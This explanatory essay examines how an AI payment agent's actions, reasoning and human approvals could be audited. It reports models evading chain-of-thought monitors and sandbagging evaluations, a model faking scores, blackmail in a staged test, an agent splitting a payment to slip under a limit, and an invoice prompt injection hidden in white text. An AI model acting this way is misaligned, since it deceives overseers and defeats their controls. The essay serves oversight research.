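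According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out requested sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the model, describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Forkast, a news site, puts the models' control over their own reasoning text at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

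In Astra's favour, OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This last point is less reassuring for the treasurer, because paying one invoice from a listed supplier needs little reasoning.

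OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a measurement with a related limit. One section measures how often Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, but counts only cases where the model writes this reasoning down. OpenAI renamed the section in a 9 September revision to make this clear.

The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. The safety experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the monitoring of reasoning valuable but "fragile".

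OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. An auditor reading a receipt therefore needs to know which model wrote the recorded reasoning, because the same reasoning, with no sign of misconduct, is weaker evidence from Astra than from Sol.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

There is still a good case for keeping the reasoning. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but some tasks are too hard for it to do without writing out its working, which someone can then read.

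Emmons and colleagues tested this argument on Google's Gemini models in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025). Their simple hint stated the wrong answer, and their complex hint gave a calculation that led to it. A much easier version of the complex hint might be the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4, with 0 to 3 standing for answers A to D. The models often followed the simple hint without saying so. They followed the complex hint only about as often as they would have picked that answer by chance, and when they did follow it, they often wrote out the calculation.

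In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, since a model that doesn't know the answer has more reason to take a hint. They measured how often the model followed the hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but disclosed it almost every time.

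This evidence strongly supports reading the reasoning on hard tasks, and it comes from newer models than the 2025 results did. In a broader study with 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI also found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only its outputs.

However, which tasks are hard depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning on several kinds of puzzle. On multiplication of large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Because GPT-5.5 needs to write out its working on this task much more than Opus 4.8 does, results for last year's model don't carry over to a newer one.

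The models also tended to write out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. Nobody told these models to hide anything. The experiment also can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work the hint out or because it was less inclined to follow a hint it had to spell out.

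Training can change how a model writes about its reasons even when nobody intends it. Dhoot and colleagues examined versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was giving in to the hint. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion. An auditor would find the second kind of text more convincing, although it is a less faithful account of why the model gave its answer.

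A current model can probably split €7,500 into two equal payments without writing out its reasoning. Spreading forty invoices over three weeks and several gateways to stay under every limit would be much harder to plan silently. If the chain of thought before 09:21 contains "two payments of 3,750 would each pass", the auditor has useful evidence that the limit played a part, but she learns very little if the text doesn't mention the limit.

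### Comparing explanations with signed actions

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes to check an agent's explanations against its receipts. The system works like this:

1. The operator writes a specification of the agent's goals, forbidden actions and triggers for extra checks.
2. A separate component signs a receipt for each tool call.
3. Small "audit agents" compare the receipts with the specification.
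4. If something looks wrong, the system asks the agent to explain its choice, and signs and stores the explanation.
5. The system compares the explanation with the receipts, and can pause the agent or block its tools.

The audit agents use three methods. Fixed rules detect a forbidden tool or an exceeded limit, and an outsider can repeat these checks as she would a reason code. A trained classifier looks for behaviour that resembles earlier violations. Semantic comparison uses language processing to judge whether the explanation fits the actions and the goals. To repeat this comparison, an outsider needs the same program and the original inputs and results, because the receipts contain only hashes of those inputs and results.

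Suppose the system asks the agent about Lindner, and the agent replies:

| Statement | What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid €7,500 in two instalments." | Two receipts for €3,750 | The statement is true |
| "I first checked Lindner's payment terms." | No receipt for opening the terms | Contradiction, if the receipts are complete |
| "The terms allow instalments." | The contract allows them | The statement is true, but the agent may not have known it |
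| "I split the payment because the invoice was overdue." | The invoice was overdue | The invoice gave the agent a possible reason, which may not have been the actual one |

It is useful to find the contradiction in the second row, but the last row would look the same if the agent had split the payment only to get past the limit. The comparison can confirm, as Gupta claims, whether "the claimed reasoning actually matches the recorded action", but many different reasons match the same action. The agent also gives this explanation after acting, when it may be able to see its own record and write something that fits.

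Gupta's experiments measured speed and traceability, but not whether a recorded explanation gave the real cause of an action. Over 150 test episodes with fairly small models, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. The share of episodes in which the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the actions rose from 0.73 to 0.85. These figures need checking because the paper's text and table disagree. The reduction in detection time over log monitoring is 12.4% in the text but about 45% when calculated from the table, and the false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the table.

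To test the cause, the auditor could change one fact at a time and run the agent again. She would need the same model, the same instructions and a simulated bank. Suppose the agent splits the Lindner invoice in 90 of 100 runs with the original facts, and in 88 of 100 when the invoice isn't due until May. That would suggest that being overdue made little difference. If it splits the invoice in only 2 of 100 runs when the limit is €10,000, the limit was probably the reason. The results would show what the agent tends to do in this situation, but she would still have to infer what happened at 09:21 on 23 March.

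### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of its text. This could help an auditor better understand why an agent made a particular decision. For each piece of text it processes, a model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates using the model's weights.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a method for reading some of these activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give the details of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

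1. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the activations at the last layer, for the current word and later ones. The result is a table of numbers known as a Jacobian.
2. They average this table over 1,000 varied texts, which leaves the effects that hold in general.
3. They multiply the average table by the activations from the moment they want to examine.
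4. They apply the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every word it knows. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with an equally strong "ant" pattern and left the rest of the activations alone, and the model answered 6.

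In 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the "spider" pattern might contain some of the answer "8". They found that swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, so the model seems to have used the animal to reach the number.

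Anthropic has used the lens to examine something closer to a motive. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". The reading may point to a motive, but it doesn't show on its own that the pattern caused the edit.

In another experiment, researchers did intervene. They staged a scenario that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive. Without the intervention, the model never did so, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these patterns and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on signs that the scenario was a test. For the Lindner payment, the auditor could similarly look for patterns just before 09:21 that relate to the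 limit, switch them off, and see whether the agent still splits the invoice.

The lens covers only part of what a model does. While a model was reading a Spanish text, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that the lens reads. The model then named the language as French but continued the text in fluent Spanish, so whatever kept it writing in Spanish did not pass through those patterns. The processing behind a routine payment might bypass them too. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which may exclude many company names.

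Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recall an earlier finding that a model's account of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. In payments, an agent that checks invoices for fraud might well set off a false alarm by showing "fraud" while doing its job properly.

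To repeat such a test for herself, the auditor would need four things:

| Requirement | What it is for | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Computing the lens and rerunning the model with a pattern changed | The model's developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| The exact inputs | Recreating the moment before the action, including the instructions, the invoice and everything the model had already written | The vendor |
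| Saved activations | Confirming that the rerun matches the original | Whoever ran the model, if they kept them |
| An agreed method | Fixing the layers, the words to look for and the size of effect that counts, before anyone sees the results | Nobody yet |

Saved activations take up far more space than receipts. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about one megabyte per token, or roughly 10 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. The vendor could store the activations elsewhere and put a hash of them in the receipt. The auditor could then read the words using the saved activations and a lens that someone else had computed, but she would need the model's weights to do the swap, which tests the cause.

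Anthropic has released code for the method, so an expert could already try it on an agent whose model has public weights. If the vendor uses Claude or GPT-6 Astra, the auditor would have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI to run the test, and would then have another signed statement from a company with an interest in how its model appears.

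## Can a receipt show that the action was wise?

On 25 March 2026, a fraudster posing as Hartwig Castings, a supplier on the treasurer's list, emails the company to say that Hartwig has a new bank account. A clerk copies the account number into the supplier records. The next day, the agent pays Hartwig's latest invoice, for €4,800, into the new account, and the company never gets the money back.

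The auditor finds nothing wrong with the records:

- The gateway's signature on the receipt is valid.
- The chain agrees with the latest outside checkpoint and with the bank statement.
- The treasurer's grant covers the payment.
- The bank confirms that the money reached the account named in the order.

Suppose instead that Hartwig really had changed banks and sent the email itself. The agent would have had the same information and made the same payment, again without anyone phoning Hartwig to check, and the receipts would be just as good. If paying was reckless in the first case, it was equally reckless in this one, though nobody would have complained.

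The auditor could be asking any of three things about the payment:

1. Did it comply with the recorded rules? It did.
2. Were the rules good? They did not mention changed bank accounts, which seems a serious omission.
3. Was it sensible to pay, given what anyone could have known on 26 March?

The answers can differ. Paying €5,050 to avoid a €2,000 penalty might be sensible even though it breaks the €5,000 limit.

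### Rerunning the rules

Toraman explicitly does not claim that the agent was "correct, safe, or wise", but the format can help with the first question. The issuer may add three hashes to a receipt, identifying the rules, the set of facts the rules may consult, and the values recorded for those facts. The issuer may also record whether the rules gave ALLOW or DENY. Gomes Marques requires a hash of the rules.

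Toraman's format also has a field for the name of the rule the gateway applied, but the name is only a label. The vendor could raise PAYMENT_LIMIT from €5,000 to €50,000 without renaming it, although the hash of the rules would change.

To rerun the decision on the Hartwig payment, the auditor would hash the rules and the inputs, compare the results with the hashes in the receipt, run the rules on the inputs, and compare her result with the recorded one. She would need four things:

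| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full text of the rules | She has a hash but nothing to run |
| The inputs, including the supplier list and the day's running total | She might use today's list instead of the one from 26 March |
| The version of the software that applied the rules | A later version might round amounts differently |
| Deterministic evaluation, so that the same rules and inputs always give the same result | A different result might mean nothing |

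The order of evaluation matters too. Suppose the vendor's first rule allowed payments of up to €5,000 to listed suppliers, and its second refused payments to accounts changed within the past week. With the same rules, inputs and hashes, a program that stops at the first matching rule would allow the Hartwig payment, while one that gives priority to refusals would block it.

A standard for rerunning decisions would therefore have to define the language the rules are written in, the permitted operations, the order of evaluation and a set of test cases. Toraman leaves this to a companion document and forbids issuers and verifiers from presenting a receipt's decision as reproducible. Velaru's *Temporal Causal Binding (TCB)* (2026) is an attempt at such a companion, but it is a self-published work in progress.

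Some inputs are also harder to reproduce than others. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agent actions at runtime, distinguishes three kinds. The auditor can rerun a comparison of €4,800 with €5,000. A supplier list can change, so she needs the copy the gateway saved. If the gateway asked an outside service for a fraud score and didn't keep the answer, she cannot rerun that part. For inputs from a language model, *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which covers evidence from agent evaluations, starts from the model's recorded output instead of calling the model again.

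Reruns can work well when a system saves everything needed to repeat its decisions. In a test of *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which places a control layer between an agent's reasoning and its actions, a separate script reconstructed the decisions for 7,500 harmless actions, and all of them matched the originals. The test covered only the designers' own system and actions it had allowed, so it doesn't show whether an outsider's software would do as well or whether reruns would reproduce refusals.

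A rerun can also reach the same decision for a different reason, so *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) requires both the decision and the main reason to match. It also describes a record of each step from the inputs to the decision. This record fails verification if it omits a required premise.

For Hartwig, the rerun would give ALLOW, matching the receipt. This doesn't prove that the gateway was using those rules on 26 March, because an older version might have given the same answer. The auditor might learn more about the quality of the rules from the set of facts they could use. If it contains the payee, the amount, the running total and the date, but not the date the account number last changed, that change could not have affected the gateway's decision.

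### Trying different rules

The auditor can also test old payments against new rules. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the evidence that agent systems keep, the companies Styra and Permit.io already offer this for ordinary access decisions. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agent actions, includes it to check whether stricter rules would have permitted past actions.

Suppose the vendor applies a new rule to the agent's last 2,000 payments, holding any payment to an account changed within the previous 30 days. The rule would have held 50 payments, of which 49 were genuine and one was Hartwig's. If confirming each account by phone costs €10 in staff time, the company would have spent €500 to save €4,800.

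The vendor chose the rule after learning about the Hartwig fraud, so the rule was bound to catch that payment and look good. A fairer test would use payments from other companies or from next year.

The rerun also leaves out how the agent would have reacted. *Faramesh* repeats the authorisation decision without rerunning the agent's reasoning. After a refusal, the real agent might have tried something else, as it did when it split the Lindner invoice. *DEMM-Bench* points out that an agent's active policy also includes its model version, prompt template and list of tools, so rerunning old requests under new gateway rules tests only part of the system.

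### Certificates of validity

A rerun in April cannot stop a payment made in March. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent prove compliance before it acts. The bank would reject any payment order without a valid proof, and would not have to trust the agent or know how it works.

Gabbay first writes the rules as a logical formula and then turns the formula into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false:

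- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their values, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product, which is zero if either is zero.
- A limit gives 0 if the number is within it and 1 if not.

Suppose the listed suppliers have the numbers 3, 8 and 12, and Hartwig is number 8. The rule that payee p must be on the list becomes (p − 3)² × (p − 8)² × (p − 12)². For Hartwig, the product is zero. For an unlisted payee with number 9, it is 36 × 1 × 9 = 324. Each payment limit adds 0 or 1. No term can be negative, so failures under different rules can't cancel out, and a total of zero means the payment satisfies every rule.

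Gabbay's worked example has nothing to do with payments. It is a proof that 2² = 4, laid out in columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Previous step | 1 (not used) | Column 1 | Column 2 |

Each column must either be a starting point, with exponent 0 and result 1, or follow from its previous step, with the same base, an exponent one higher, and a result equal to the base times the previous result. For column 3, the second option gives (2 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² + (4 − 4)² = 0, so the column passes. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the starting-point option gives (2 − 0)² + (5 − 1)² = 20 and the second option gives 1. Their product is 20, so the column fails.

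A table with only column 3 also fails, even though 2² is 4, because the step that column 3 depends on is missing. For Gabbay, this is the difference between an action that complies and one that carries evidence of its compliance.

A cryptographic proof system turns the table into a short proof that some set of data makes the total zero. The bank would receive this proof instead of the table, and can check it without repeating the calculation. In the zero-knowledge version, the proof also hides private data, such as the rest of the supplier list. The certificate contains the proof, the proposed action, the public data, and identifiers for the rules, the compiler that translated them, and the proof system's settings.

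### What the proofs cost

Gabbay reports no measurements, but two prototypes give some idea of the cost. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that proves an amount is within a limit without revealing it. Like Ed25519, it uses points on a curve:

1. The prover commits to the amount v by computing C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed points and r is a random number that hides v.
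2. The verifier subtracts C from the limit times G. The result is a commitment to the money left under the limit.
3. The prover shows that both v and the remainder lie between 0 and 2³² − 1.

With a limit of €5,000, an amount of €4,800 leaves a remainder of 20,000 cents, which is in the range. An amount of €7,500 would leave −250,000 cents. The arithmetic turns negative numbers into very large positive ones outside the range, so the proof would fail.

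Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype that proves an agent's plan satisfies a small, fixed policy. The measurements are as follows:

| | Gopalakrishna | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández |
|---|---|---|
| Create a proof | 6.2 ms | 352 ms |
| Verify a proof | 1.0 ms | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 608 bytes | 805 bytes |
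| Basis of the timing | One range statement, median | Average of 20 runs, including program start-up |

The second column looks worse than it would in a running service because it includes start-up time. The first column looks slightly too good because it times one range statement, and a limit needs two. Either system would probably be fast enough for supplier payments.

Proving that a language model ran correctly takes far more computation than proving that a payment stayed within its limits. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A certificate can therefore cover the limits on a payment with little computation, but not the agent's decision to make it.

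### Proofs about the wrong thing

The Hartwig payment would have received a valid certificate because it satisfied every rule. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate does not prove "that the policy was wisely chosen" or that the compiler is free of bugs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that a payment nobody should have authorised can still have a valid proof if the encoded policy differs from the one the organisation intended.

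There is still a good case for certificates, because much of a payments clerk's care lies in knowing which checks to make, and a company can write many of them down. After the Hartwig fraud, it could require that an account be unchanged for 30 days or that someone confirm it by phone. If the formula included that rule, an agent could not get a certificate by skipping the check. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a fraudster who knows about it can wait until the 30 days have passed.

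The inputs also have to be true. If the clerk ticks "confirmed by phone" without calling, the proof will be valid and the money will still be lost. Gopalakrishna similarly notes that a proof concerns the value the prover committed to, which may differ from the value in the company's records. Gopalakrishna proposes tying each proof to an attestation of the program that read the value, but has tested this only with a mock attestation service. An attested program can also still receive false data.

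*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is to have outside institutions sign the facts that the rules use. A signed statement from the receiving bank that the new account did not belong to Hartwig would probably have stopped the payment. This check would not have helped if the fraudster had used forged papers to open an account in Hartwig's name.

Facts can also change after the check. If the gateway verifies the proof at 09:00, someone changes the account number at 09:04, and the payment leaves at 09:05, the proof concerns outdated facts. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández include the surrounding circumstances in their formal model, but their prototype doesn't yet do so. Even a complete version would only prevent someone from swapping those circumstances at the time of the check, not from changing them later.

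Some criteria are hard to reduce to arithmetic. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, and another is whether an email looks suspicious. If a language model answers such a question, the system can record what the model read and answered, but it can't prove that the answer was sound.

### Records for judging prudence

A reviewer who wants to know whether the Hartwig payment was sensible needs more than the rules and the result:

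| Record | For the Hartwig payment | What it helps the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The account changed the day before, after an email from an unfamiliar address; the company had an older phone number for Hartwig | Whether there was a warning, and how easily someone could have followed it up |
| Alternatives considered | Pay at once, hold the invoice, or phone Hartwig first | Whether a safer choice was available |
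| Expected losses | The chance of fraud, the €4,800 at stake, and any charge for paying late | Whether the safer choice was worth its cost |
| Checks skipped | Nobody phoned, and nobody compared the sender's address with earlier emails | Whether the omission was deliberate, and who was responsible |

The first record should include information that the agent could have obtained but didn't. A log of what the agent read would leave out the phone number if the agent never looked it up, so the reviewer also needs the supplier records as they stood on 26 March. The agent's list of alternatives is useful but has the same weakness as the agent's other stated reasons.

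The gateway could put a hash of this file in the receipt and get an outside timestamp before it releases the payment. The vendor could not then add a thoughtful list of alternatives after the loss, and the treasurer could not add a warning that nobody had at the time. This is probably the most useful way signed records can help someone judge whether an action was prudent.

### A standard and a judge

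One way to judge the payment is to compare the average loss from fraud with the cost of a call. If one changed account in 50 is fraudulent, paying €4,800 without a call loses €96 on average, so a €10 call that catches every fraud is worth making. The two costs are equal at one in 480. At one in 5,000, the average loss is 96 cents, and the call costs more than it saves.

But the reviewer might use a different standard, such as what a careful payments clerk would have done or whether the contract required a call for every changed account. At a fraud rate of one in 5,000, a comparison of costs would justify the agent's decision not to call, but that decision might still breach the contract. The receipts don't establish which standard applies. Someone with authority has to choose one, preferably in the contract before anything goes wrong, and then apply it to facts that may be incomplete.

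Even the cost comparison depends on a disputable estimate. The rate of one in 50 matches the vendor's rerun, but that count includes the Hartwig fraud. If the other 49 changes came earlier, the company's records on 26 March showed 49 changed accounts and no fraud. The vendor could fairly object to using a rate that nobody could have calculated at the time. The treasurer could answer that a careful company would also have considered warnings from its bank, since 49 cases are too few to rule out a fraud rate of one in 50.

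### Knowing how it turned out

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In five studies published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and monetary gambles to students, including how they turned out. The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes did affect them.

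Knowing the outcome can also change how likely a loss seems to have been. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about a city's precautions against flooding. About three quarters of the participants who judged the case before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify further precautions. A majority of those who judged it after a flood found the decision not to take further precautions negligent, and this group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference. Telling the auditor to ignore the €4,800 loss may therefore not be enough.

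The outcome still provides some evidence. Three frauds in a month would show that an estimate of one in 5,000 was probably wrong, but not that anyone had reason to doubt it when the first payment went out.

A better approach is to keep the outcome from the reviewer until she has decided. The vendor could give her the files for 20 payments to recently changed accounts, including Hartwig's, and ask which ones she would have held. She could use the timestamps to check that each file dates from before its outcome. If she would have approved the Hartwig payment and the others, it is hard to call that payment reckless. If she would have held all 20, the problem is how the agent handles changed accounts, and luck had as much to do with the other 19 suppliers being paid as care did.

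The company should choose some of these files at random, including some from months when it lost nothing. If it reviewed payments only after a loss, it would never examine this one if Hartwig had really sent the email, and the agent would keep paying changed accounts without a call.

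## Can a receipt show that the action was freely chosen?

After the Hartwig fraud, the company has its finance director approve every payment with her own key. On 30 March, the agent prepares a payment of €4,200 to Osterkamp Gears, a supplier on the treasurer's list. The company has been disputing the invoice because half the gears were faulty, but the agent writes in its request that the dispute is settled. The director approves the request at 17:42, the last of 31 in her queue, and the bank pays.

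Nobody had settled the dispute. Osterkamp's invoice file contained a line of white text on a white background, readable by software, stating that the company had accepted the goods.

The director's signature matches the payment, the payment is within the treasurer's limits, and the money went to Osterkamp's real account. The auditor still wants to know whether the director really agreed to the payment, and whether the agent chose to make it on its own or because of Osterkamp's text.

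### What counts as agreement

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, mainly about medicine and research, says that a person authorising something must act intentionally, understand what they are authorising, and be free of controlling influence from others. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

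The director could have failed any of these conditions and still produced a valid signature:

| What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|
| The request wrongly described the dispute as settled | Understanding, through deception |
| Her manager threatened to dismiss her unless she approved | Freedom from control |
| She had approved 30 requests and clicked the next one without reading it | Understanding, and perhaps intention |
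| Her screen showed €420 while the software signed €4,200 | Understanding, through a misleading display |

If the director signs this payment under threat, her signature is identical to the one she would have given willingly.

The company could give her a second key that produces valid signatures but silently alerts a trusted colleague, much as some burglar alarms accept a special code entered under duress. This might help against a robber but probably not against a manager, because she may be as afraid of raising the alarm as of refusing.

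### What you see is what you sign

The director cannot read a hash, so she depends on software to show her the payment it represents. Security engineers call the goal "what you see is what you sign", a phrase from the title of a 1998 paper by Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen. A system can fail to meet this goal in several ways.

The screen may show something other than what the software signs. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page on which staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved transfers, so the staff signed a different transfer from the routine one they saw. The thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency.

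The screen may also be accurate but show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and counts uninformative approval requests as a factor in 31. In one example, the user sees a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, and approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, "Pay Osterkamp €4,200" correctly describes the payment but leaves out the dispute.

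A document can also look different to different readers. The director could have studied Osterkamp's invoice for ten minutes without seeing the white text that the agent read.

A separate device with its own screen would protect the director from an altered web page if the device computed the hash itself and showed the payee and amount in plain words. It would not have helped with Osterkamp, because the payee and amount were correct.

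### How often do people stop a bad request?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Perfectly attentive users would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

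Experiments with requests that people should question are more informative. Anthropic hired testers for one such experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave people tasks to complete with an agent that an attacker had compromised.

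| Study | Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | During a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command | 13.6% refused it |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions went beyond the assigned task | They approved 40.3%, 46.1% or 66.8% of the requests for these actions, depending on the design |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, 89% with a degree | The agent deceived them during realistic tasks | 8.6%, 20.0% or 25.0% noticed something odd, depending on the warning |

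In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of this drop may be because testers who got through 50 requests were quicker to click from the start. Testers were also in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

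Still, if the director is like these testers, her approval is only weak evidence that a payment is safe. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and she approves 98% of the safe ones. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about one in 1,134 approved requests will be dangerous. If she catches 5%, the figure is one in 1,032.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, people approved every action themselves. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them. In the third, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the requests for actions outside the task that came back to them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

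No real money was at stake, and the people who set rules saw only the requests they had chosen to be asked about, so the three approval rates are not strictly comparable. An action outside the task can also be welcome. Of the 109 people asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight, 98 said yes, and many may have been glad of the help. An approval in the log could be a considered choice or a mistake.

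When Li and colleagues varied the warning, 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on screen, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them. These figures include people who answered "unsure". Confidence made almost no difference, as 8.0% of the more confident users and 8.9% of the less confident users noticed a problem. The auditor would therefore learn little by asking the director how sure she had felt.

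Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure, so software should not assume from them that the user wants to approve the same thing in future. By the same reasoning, thirty past approvals of Osterkamp's invoices are not evidence that the director wanted to pay this one.

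Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its individual requests. They probably reject some plans because they disagree with the design, but the difference suggests that the director might do better with five substantial decisions a week than with 31 small ones in an afternoon.

### Recording more about the approval

The approval software could record what happened around the click as well as the signature:

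| Record | What the auditor could learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The text on the screen | The request described the dispute as settled | Whether the director read it |
| Time spent | Two seconds is too short to read 200 words | Whether two minutes went on reading or on a phone call |
| Options offered | She could refuse, hold the payment or ask a question | Whether refusing would have cost her anything |
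| Documents opened | She never opened the dispute file | Whether she already knew what was in it |
| Earlier requests | This was her 31st that day | Whether she was tired |

The text on the screen is probably the most valuable of these, because it could show that the agent's request had misled the director. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers changed only the text that testers saw, and approving it never ran anything dangerous, so a log of the commands that ran would not show what the testers had agreed to. The record of the text needs protection too, since software altered to deceive the director could also save a false copy of her screen.

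Time and activity are weaker evidence of oversight than they appear. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent's programming work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but in many cases never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. The paper concludes that activity, confidence and a correct final result are each unreliable signs of real oversight. A log of the director's clicks would be unreliable evidence for the same reason.

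Vendors would also adapt to whatever the contract rewards. If 30 seconds on screen counts as proof of care, the vendor can disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds.

An option to refuse matters only if refusing has an effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent had found a permitted alternative or got around the refusals.

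Farley lets the issuer of a receipt record "consent" as a kind of evidence and mark it "satisfied". Unless someone independent has signed that entry, it is only the gateway's claim. If the director signed it herself, the auditor would know that she had signed a statement about her consent, but she could have done so out of habit or under threat.

The company could check how carefully the director usually reads by occasionally adding a harmless test payment with an obvious fault to her queue. Her approvals deserve some weight if she stops 18 of 20 such payments, but very little if she stops 2. The auditor would still have to infer what happened at 17:42 on 30 March.

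### An instruction in the invoice

The white text in Osterkamp's invoice is a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C explains why this works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as a single run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and documents. Developers can mark which parts are documents and train the model to give them less authority, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

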